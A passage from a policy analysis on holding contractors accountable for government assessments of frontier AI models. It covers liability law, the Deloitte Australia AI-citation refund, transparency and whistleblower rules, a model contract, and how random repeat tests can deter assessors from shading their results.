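An American agency could also ask the Justice Department to use the False Claims Act, as the department did against USIS. A firm that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not ordinary carelessness. The Act probably applies if the firm billed for six weeks of elicitation and did two, but it doesn't apply if the firm billed honestly for two weeks, even if it was badly wrong to think two were enough. The government must also show that the falsehood was material to its decision to pay, which is difficult if officials knew of the shortcut and kept paying.

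Either government could stop hiring the firm. American agencies can debar a contractor from federal work, usually for up to three years. Debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the firm, so a firm that dismisses the manager responsible and changes its procedures can often avoid it. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, lets buyers exclude a supplier whose breach of an earlier public contract led to termination, damages or a settlement. The Act also created a central debarment list.

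A specialist assessor would fear a ban more than a capped claim for damages, but an agency that imposed one would have to find another assessor.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found many errors in it, according to SightsIn Plus.

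On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked the department about the errors. Its query, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also listed a journal article that didn't seem to exist and a citation that gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. CFO Dive, citing the Associated Press, also mentions a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

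Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) has released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a language model to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors, but the employment department replied that nobody had told it about the role of AI.

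At the department's request, Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. In October the firm's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), an Australian Financial Review story.

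Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. If so, losing a fifth of the fee over bad references may be about right. But Deloitte based that assurance on a review that it called independent and that its own chief risk officer directed. The department had to replace the corrected report with another in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

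The original contract may also have promised less than it seemed to. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) opens with a warning that the work was "advisory in nature" and didn't follow Australian auditing and assurance standards, so it offered less assurance than a minister who saw only the title would have expected.

Deloitte had won the job as a member of a government panel of approved advisers. The Finance Department had suspended another member, McNair, from that panel for a year over problems that an outside report traced to one employee, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). In December 2025 officials told senators that Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing too (Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025)). No outcome seems to be public. The Finance briefing lists at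 least four Deloitte contracts active in the second half of 2025, together worth A$26.8 million, including one with Finance itself. Three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the supplier code of conduct, according to the briefing, but those reports cover only consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, so the welfare review was too small to appear.

The Australian firm is legally separate from the Deloitte firms that write AI tests for Britain and the United States, but buyers of AI assessments should worry about how the errors came out. Anyone with a library catalogue could check whether a book existed. The Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* that the government was relying on whistleblowers and the media to catch its contractors. In the invented case, even a diligent academic would find nothing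 wrong with the published report, because it wouldn't mention the four missing weeks.

### What the victims could claim

The victims' families have no contract with anyone involved. The developer is the most obvious defendant, since it released the model and has the most money, but it would cite the government's assessment as evidence that it had taken care. In the United States, the agency is largely protected from lawsuits. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence makes exceptions for policy choices and for misrepresentation, and a decision to trust and repeat a contractor's report could fall under either.

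A contractor has much less protection than the agency, and two Supreme Court rulings in 2026 made that clearer. Both turn on older cases.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company built dikes in the Missouri River on the government's instructions, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farmland. The US Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable because it had stayed within the authority the government had validly given it. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026, a company that ran an immigration detention centre argued that *Yearsley* gave it a share of the government's immunity. The Court rejected this argument in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. It held that *Yearsley* provides a defence for contractors that have acted lawfully, and that a contractor that loses on this defence before trial can't appeal until the trial is over.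 That makes claims more expensive to fight and gives victims a better chance of seeing internal documents.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned, and his father argued that it was because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward instead of inward. The government's contract had specified the outward-opening hatch. The Court held that a manufacturer is protected from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers.

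In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited that protection for contractors in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The Court held, six to three, that federal law didn't block his suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. It didn't decide whether Fluor was negligent.

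The majority relied partly on an example from *Boyle*, in which the government buys an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. A state can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the manufacturer can obey both the state and the contract. A contract for "adequate elicitation" is much like this one. Nobody in government told the firm to stop after two weeks, so neither *Yearsley* nor *Boyle* should protect it. If the agency had ordered exactly two weeks of testing with a fixed set of prompts, the firm would have a good defence. Tighter instructions therefore give officials more control over an assessment but make it harder for victims to sue the contractor.

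Justice Alito, dissenting, expected Fluor to blame the military at trial and to demand sensitive documents and testimony from commanders. An AI assessor would probably blame the agency that hired it and demand similar evidence. In a case about classified tests, the government could then invoke the state secrets privilege. In 2010, that privilege ended a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, over its alleged part in the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners.

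Even without a federal defence, the families would have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care. Fluor supervised the bomber and the company in *Yearsley* built the dikes, but an assessor only writes a report, and the harm comes through the developer who relies on it and the criminal who uses the model. American courts differ on whether there is a duty in such cases. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, supports liability when someone carelessly gives false information and another person's reliance on it physically injures people the first person should have expected to be in danger. That fits the invented case fairly well, although the firm would argue that the attackers' crime broke the chain of causation.

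English courts have ruled both ways on whether an inspector owes a duty to people outside the contract. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a ship inspector who had passed a damaged vessel as fit to sail owed no duty to the owners of the cargo that sank with it. Three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured in it. The aircraft case is closer to an attack that kills people, because it involved physical injury. But a court might be more cautious about finding a duty for a released model, which could endanger anyone, whereas a bad aircraft inspection endangers a handful of people. The liability cap in the firm's contract wouldn't bind the families, because they never signed it.

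### Sixteen years against CACI

The best-known attempt to hold an intelligence contractor liable reached a verdict under a different kind of law, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law (Just Security). In 2008, three Iraqis who had been held at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and 2004 sued CACI, which supplied interrogators there. According to Fortune (2024), they alleged that CACI's staff had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees, not that the staff had inflicted the abuse themselves. Only two claims, both under the statute, were left when a jury awarded each man $14 million in November 2024.

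An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue over modern human rights violations under that statute. On 28 August the appeals court reversed itself and ordered the case dismissed. It rejected the men's argument that their claims resembled piracy, one of the three violations the statute still covers (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026)). The men asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from their lawyers.

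The statute could not have helped the water victims even before *Cisco*, because a careless test doesn't violate international law. Ordinary state negligence law, which Hencely used, could cover a bad assessment. But lawsuits can be slow. The men suing CACI have spent 18 years in court, and as things stand CACI owes them nothing.

Some contractors can also limit their liability in advance. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve anti-terrorism products and services, which limits the seller's liability after a terrorist attack to a set amount of insurance. A firm that tests models for terrorist uses could plausibly apply. Such limits can serve the public as well as industry, because unlimited liability might drive small nonprofits out of the work or lead assessors to call every model dangerous.

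### What a legislature could find out

GAO in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain can examine how an agency bought an assessment and whether it got what it paid for. They might do well in the invented case, since weekly reports with no mention of elicitation after the second week are the kind of evidence auditors look for. They would be less able to tell whether another month would have revealed the danger. GAO's work on intelligence contractors had the same limit.

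Legislators can also ask questions. An Australian Senate committee took up the Deloitte review in October 2025, about seven weeks after the first press report (Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee, *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26*, 2025). The US Congress can subpoena a contractor, and British committees regularly call company executives to give evidence.

The case becomes harder if several contractors share the work. Suppose one firm writes the threat model and assumes a lone attacker with no training. A second recruits untrained volunteers, as instructed. A third runs the tests for the full six weeks and grades them fairly. The real attackers are two people, one of whom used to maintain control systems. Every firm met its contract, and an official approved each step. A court that considers each defendant separately may find that none was negligent.

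A public inquiry can examine everyone involved in a failure. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, an inquiry examined the manufacturers of the cladding and insulation, the bodies that certified them, the architect, the builders and the government. It found serious failings in fire testing by the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, privatised in 1997, that tested materials for both ministers and manufacturers. It also found that a test the laboratory carried out for the government in 2001 had shown similar cladding burning violently, and that the government had kept the result confidential and had not tightened its rules. The inquiry could compel people to give evidence, but it took seven years to finish, and British inquiries cannot decide who is legally liable.

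### What the press could find out

A reporter who suspected the firm would want its testing logs. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI's parent ministry and any information a firm holds on the ministry's behalf, but it does not cover private firms directly. Section 43 lets officials withhold information if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, but only if secrecy would serve the public interest more than disclosure. After 30 deaths, the reporter would have a strong argument for disclosure. Officials could still refuse on national security grounds, and an appeal can take months or years.

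The Faculty order form shows how officials use these exemptions when nothing has gone wrong. DSIT cited section 43 to remove the contract's reference number, the estimated charges and the limit on computing costs. It cited section 40, which protects personal information, to remove names, which is normal. But it also used section 40 to remove the contract's start and end dates and Faculty's company registration number, which anyone can look up on the public register. None of these is obviously personal information. These redactions look like careless editing, but they also make the form harder to match with an award notice.

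The reporter has fewer arguments for disclosure under American law. Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outsiders. For decades, many courts required the government to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops had taken in food stamps. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

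An assessor could say that of nearly all its methods, and this exemption doesn't require weighing the public interest against the firm's. A 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold a record only if they foresee some harm from releasing it, but courts disagree about what that means for commercial information. The newspaper would have a better chance of getting the agency's own analysis, which didn't come from an outsider, unless the agency called it internal advice or classified it.

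### The tester who knew

Someone at the firm knows that the elicitation stopped after two weeks. US law protects contractors' employees who report gross mismanagement of a contract, a breach of law related to it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An inspector general investigates any retaliation, and the agency can order the firm to reinstate the employee with back pay. Employees can't sign this protection away in a confidentiality agreement.

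Stopping early may not count as gross mismanagement, and a tester may not be able to call the danger specific before an attack. The law also excludes contractors' staff at intelligence agencies, who have separate and narrower protection. This exclusion has mattered more since June 2026, when the NSA took on a central role in testing frontier models.

British law is more generous in that the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect a worker who goes to the press. The worker must reasonably believe the information is true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter with the employer first or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up. The worker loses this protection if the disclosure breaks the Official Secrets Act. The 1998 Act also doesn't cover everyone who works on an assessment. A self-employed expert hired for a week to grade answers or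 a volunteer in an uplift study may have no protection.

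## Which safeguards would make contracted AI assessment answerable?

The agency in the invented water case could have protected itself more easily before signing, by having the contract require full testing logs as the work went on. Officials could then have seen, while there was still time to delay the release, that elicitation had stopped after two weeks.

### A model contract for biological testing

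Suppose the same agency now pays a firm £400,000 to find out whether new frontier models help novices with dangerous biology. The firm will write test questions and run an uplift study. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest funding outside groups to develop uplift studies that use unclassified knowledge, but having public bodies build tests of detailed bioweapon instructions, which may need classified information and deep access to the model. This contract therefore covers only unclassified work. It has eight clauses besides the usual terms.

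1. *The contractor lists its owners, its large donors and every AI developer that has paid it in the past three years, with amounts. It updates the list each quarter, and the agency publishes it.* Award notices don't give this information, and much of what the public knows about Faculty's AI clients comes from the press. The list should include free model access and computing credits, because an assessor can depend on those as much as on fees.

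2. *The contractor tells the agency within five working days of agreeing to sell 10% or more of itself. The agency may then end the contract and keep the work.* If this duty had begun only when Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty, officials would have had no time to plan. The 10% threshold is there because Meta bought 49% of Scale, which a clause about "control" might miss. The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a stronger version for licensed auditors, who would lose their licence if a material change compromised their independence from the AI industry.

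3. *The contractor doesn't assess a model whose developer has paid it in the past year, and it takes no paid work from that developer for a year afterwards.* Without the second half, a firm could still soften a report in the hope of being hired later. The bar applies to one developer at a time. SecureBio, which Anthropic names as one of its evaluators, couldn't test Claude for the agency but could test models from companies that aren't its clients.

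4. *The agency pays agreed daily rates up to a ceiling. No payment depends on what the contractor finds, how many tests it finishes or whether it reports before a launch.* This clause removes the incentive that USIS had to skip reviews. Trahan's bill forbids developers to tie a compliance auditor's pay to the results, but that wording would still allow a fee per file. Daily rates do tempt a firm to bill extra days, though logs make padding easier to spot. The agency could also pay a bonus when a repeat test confirms the first result, as in Gujarat, because that rewards accuracy whichever way the result comes out.

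5. *The contractor may publish its findings 60 days after delivery, without details that would help an attacker. If the agency blocks publication or changes the conclusions, the contractor may send the full report and its objections to the national audit office.* This clause is for cases like the pause on CAISI's reports, or the summary of the reactor study that described its contents poorly. In biology the second route matters more, since officials will often have good reasons for secrecy. An audit office may not be able to judge the science, but it can ask why the agency's summary differs from the report. The clause can't stop the agency from hiring someone else next time.

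6. *Every week, the contractor delivers all prompts, answers, scripts, grades and hours worked, including failed attempts, changes to the grading rules and any access the developer refused.* Open Philanthropy notes that prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning all affect how a model performs, so nobody can properly repeat a test without knowing these settings. The state needs its own copy, too, or it can lose access to the results when a contract ends, as the Pentagon's weapons testers did in 2025. Logs of biological tests are themselves dangerous, so the agency also has to pay for secure storage.

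7. *The contractor hires no subcontractor without written consent. Every subcontractor accepts these clauses, and the contractor answers for its work.* AISI's fund manager paid for outside evaluations, but the award notice named none of the evaluators. Under Trahan's bill, auditors would name their subcontractors when they apply for a licence, pass on their own duties to them and remain fully responsible.

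8. *The agency may have anyone repeat any part of the work, without saying in advance which part. If it shows that the contractor deliberately shaded a result, the contractor repays the whole fee.* Shading here means reporting a result that an honest test wouldn't have produced, either by changing the marks or by secretly testing less than promised.

### Which of these clauses exist already?

Faculty's order form for AISI includes parts of three of these safeguards: public ownership of the results, weekly reports and pay by rate card. The British government's standard terms for such purchases usually go further. They require a supplier to report conflicts of interest and keep records that the buyer can audit, and they let the buyer end the contract after a change of control it hasn't approved. If Faculty was still working for AISI when Accenture bought the company, DSIT presumably had that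 option.

The European Commission's standard service contract normally requires contractors to get written permission before subcontracting and to report any conflict of interest promptly. The AI Act also requires experts to be independent of AI providers, but only when the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model on its behalf. In the United States, NIST pays Analygence by the hour for cyber tests, and the federal rules on organisational conflicts of interest apply to NIST's contractors.

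No public document seems to show a government contract that bars an assessor from testing a current client's model, lets the assessor publish over the agency's objection, or provides for unannounced repeat tests, though some unpublished contracts may be stricter. It is unclear whether owning the "results" entitles AISI to a record of every failed attempt. A right to publish is evidently workable, since METR's staff inside Anthropic already have one, subject to some redactions.

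### How many results should the agency repeat?

The clause on repeat tests deters shading only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Let *g* be what the assessor gains by shading a result, *p* the share of results that the agency repeats, *d* the chance that a repeat exposes the shading, and *L* what the assessor then loses. The expected penalty is *p × d × L*, so honesty pays when

*p × d × L > g*, or equivalently *p > g ÷ (d × L)*.

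Suppose *L* is the £400,000 fee. A firm might gain £50,000 by softening a result, perhaps as expected profit from future work, or £200,000 by cutting elicitation short. The agency would have to repeat more than these shares:

| Chance that a repeat exposes the shading | Gain of £50,000 | Gain of £200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | Even 100% only breaks even |
| 25% | 50% | Impossible |
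| 10% | Impossible | Impossible |

Nobody has measured these detection rates for AI. Repeating a fixed set of questions might realistically expose altered marks 90% of the time. A repeat assessment could easily expose weak elicitation 25% of the time or less, because the second team may also fail to draw out what the model can do. Gujarat's back-checkers repeated 20% of readings. In the £50,000 case, that share would be enough only if each repeat had more than a 62.5% chance of exposing the shading.

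Honest results can also fail a repeat. The Frontier Model Forum warns that frontier models don't always give the same answer twice, and that small changes to a prompt can have surprising effects on results. If repeats wrongly flag a share *f* of honest results, and the agency penalises every mismatch, the condition becomes *p × (d − f) × L > g*. With a gain of £50,000, a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the agency has to repeat about 42% of results instead of 25%. An honest firm would then expect to lose about £33,000 per result, so it would either raise its price or not bid. Officials should therefore open the logs after a mismatch, and require the refund only if they find deliberate shading.

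The best reason to insist on good logs is probably that they also reduce the number of repeats needed. If they raise the chance of exposing shading from 25% to 90%, the share that must be repeated in the £50,000 case falls from 50% to 14%.

A firm that shades its results is easier to catch if it has to alter many of them separately. Suppose the agency repeats 20% of the tests, and each repeat of a shaded test has a 25% chance of exposing the shading. A firm that shades one result then has a 5% chance of being caught, while a firm that shades ten has about a 40% chance. But a firm can lower every score with a single decision to use weak elicitation, and a second team with the same outdated scaffolding will miss it every time.

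A larger penalty would help in theory. If exclusion from future contracts cost the firm £2 million, then even at a 25% detection rate the agency would need to repeat only 10% of results in the £50,000 case. But the firm may not believe the threat if the agency has nobody else to hire.

The agency also has to choose which results to repeat. The Forum says that assessors most often rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is sensible, but the agency should also pick some at random so that contractors can't predict the selection, as USIS staff allegedly did. The agency can also repeat only part of an assessment. Regrading a tenth of the answers from an uplift study costs far less than recruiting new volunteers, although it wouldn't show whether the first volunteers were really novices.

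Confidentiality is another obstacle to repeating an assessment, because a second team needs the same questions and nearly the same version of the model. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the US testing centre is working with a nonprofit on ways to run evaluations while keeping the model, data or questions confidential. That could eventually make repeat assessments easier to arrange.

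### Who would do the checking?

A contract is of little use if nobody on the government's side can read the logs. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 include several larger remedies.

The most direct safeguard is a core of government testers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would embed government evaluators inside AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists also calls for a stronger public centre in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, arguing that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

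The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) under the Commerce Department, with the same limits on outside business that the Aerospace Corporation accepted. The federation's later proposal, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), would use existing centres such as MITRE's and IDA's to check the NSA's classified testing.

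Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The framework also mentions a common industry fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had already described such a fund in more detail in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Their fund would choose and pay the assessors, and each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI.

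The remaining option is to have two assessors test the same model without seeing each other's work. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this, though the AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to give access to more than one evaluator. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, calls for "blind model evaluations", but that may only mean testers don't know whose model they are testing.

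| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testers | Very roughly £2 million to £4.4 million a year in salaries for 30 researchers, at AISI's advertised rates | AISI has a team already; most SAFE AI Act measures would start 18 months after it became law | Low public pay, and ministers control the budget |
| FFRDC for AI | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a small one | About 18 months for a new centre, less for an existing one | Dependence on one sponsor |
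| Random assignment | Little beyond the cost of vetting assessors | Has to wait for a vetted pool | Too few specialists in biology |
| Two blind assessors | About double the testing bill | No delay if both work at once | Both may miss the same thing |
| Fund paid by developers | $10 million to $50 million a year from each large developer | Fast if voluntary; a compulsory levy needs a law | The people who run it may favour developers or the government |

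Pay is the main argument for an FFRDC. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. An FFRDC could pay more than the civil service, though probably less than the companies. The Software Engineering Institute, the proposal's comparison for a full-sized laboratory, has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

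The proposed laboratory's conflicting roles are a more serious problem than its cost. It would look for security risks in American models and also help promote American AI exports. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role when it withheld its alarming accident calculations. A laboratory meant to produce unwelcome findings about AI models shouldn't also have to help sell them.

Existing FFRDCs could start sooner because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. The Federation of American Scientists concedes an extra assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable. But IDA, one of the candidates it names, lost Pentagon work in 2025, which showed how vulnerable such a centre is to its sponsor.

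Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, and Anthropic deserves credit for proposing a rule that would bind it too. The rule would make little difference in biology if the pool contained only three organisations, especially if they had the same donors. Trahan's bill would license auditors but let each developer pick its own. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, GAO would report every year on the auditors' independence. These reports might reveal a drift towards leniency but wouldn't remove the incentive for it.

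Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that such licensing schemes are circular. To police private assessors, a government needs people who can challenge technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful firms. If it had them, it would have much less reason to outsource. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. But he accepts that this works poorly for extreme catastrophes, where the losses would exceed anything an insurer could pay. These include the worst biological attacks, so insurance is a weak substitute for this contract.

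Weil's circularity is less of a problem for repeat tests. A government might need hundreds of people to do all its AI testing itself, but far fewer to repeat a fifth of it and read the logs.

Hiring two assessors who work blind to each other means doing all of the work twice. The extra expense is justified mainly where it is hard to detect an assessor shading its findings, as in elicitation, and where a wrong answer could be disastrous. It would be wasteful for a fixed question set. Blinding may also be difficult in practice, since biosecurity specialists tend to know each other and the developer would know about both teams.

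The fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie is the strongest option on funding. One large developer's contribution would at least roughly match the US testing centre's entire annual allocation of $10 million. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. But an independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene its founders. The proposal would also benefit organisations like SaferAI, where Tlaie was a fellow. State control would reduce the developers' influence but give ministers more. A statutory levy with a board that neither developers nor ministers can dismiss looks better than either arrangement, but it would take longer to set up.

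The public testers should probably come first, because all the other remedies depend on someone in government who can rate assessors or work out why two of them disagree. A team of 30 would also cost little compared with what AISI already commits to contractors.

### Would anyone still bid?

A fair objection to the model contract is that its strict terms would leave the agency without a qualified bidder. Thurnherr and colleagues say that few people are currently proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations. Many of them learned by testing models for developers. A firm that earns £300,000 a year from one developer won't give up that income for a single £400,000 contract.

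Most of the eight clauses don't exclude anyone, though. Listing clients, delivering logs and asking before subcontracting are mostly paperwork, and a firm's refusal to do them is useful information for the agency. Only the refund and the bar on current clients could drive away good bidders.

The agency can relax the bar on firms with developer clients. Such a firm could write test questions before anyone knows which models will be tested, and another firm could run the tests and grade the answers. If no unconflicted firm can do the job, a senior official could waive the bar in writing, publish the reason and have public testers repeat a much larger share of the results. Longer contracts would also help, because a firm with three years of public work ahead of it can more easily turn down a developer's money.

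Small nonprofits have more to fear from the refund than Deloitte does. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could temporarily take on liability for outside assessors and negotiate access to models on their behalf. Covering honest mistakes seems reasonable, but if governments also covered deliberate slanting of findings, *L* would fall towards zero and no number of repeats would deter anyone.

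Biology also has some bidders, since several firms competed for each of Deloitte's chemical and biological contracts with AISI. DSIT could ask those firms which of the eight clauses they would refuse to sign and what they would charge to accept the rest.
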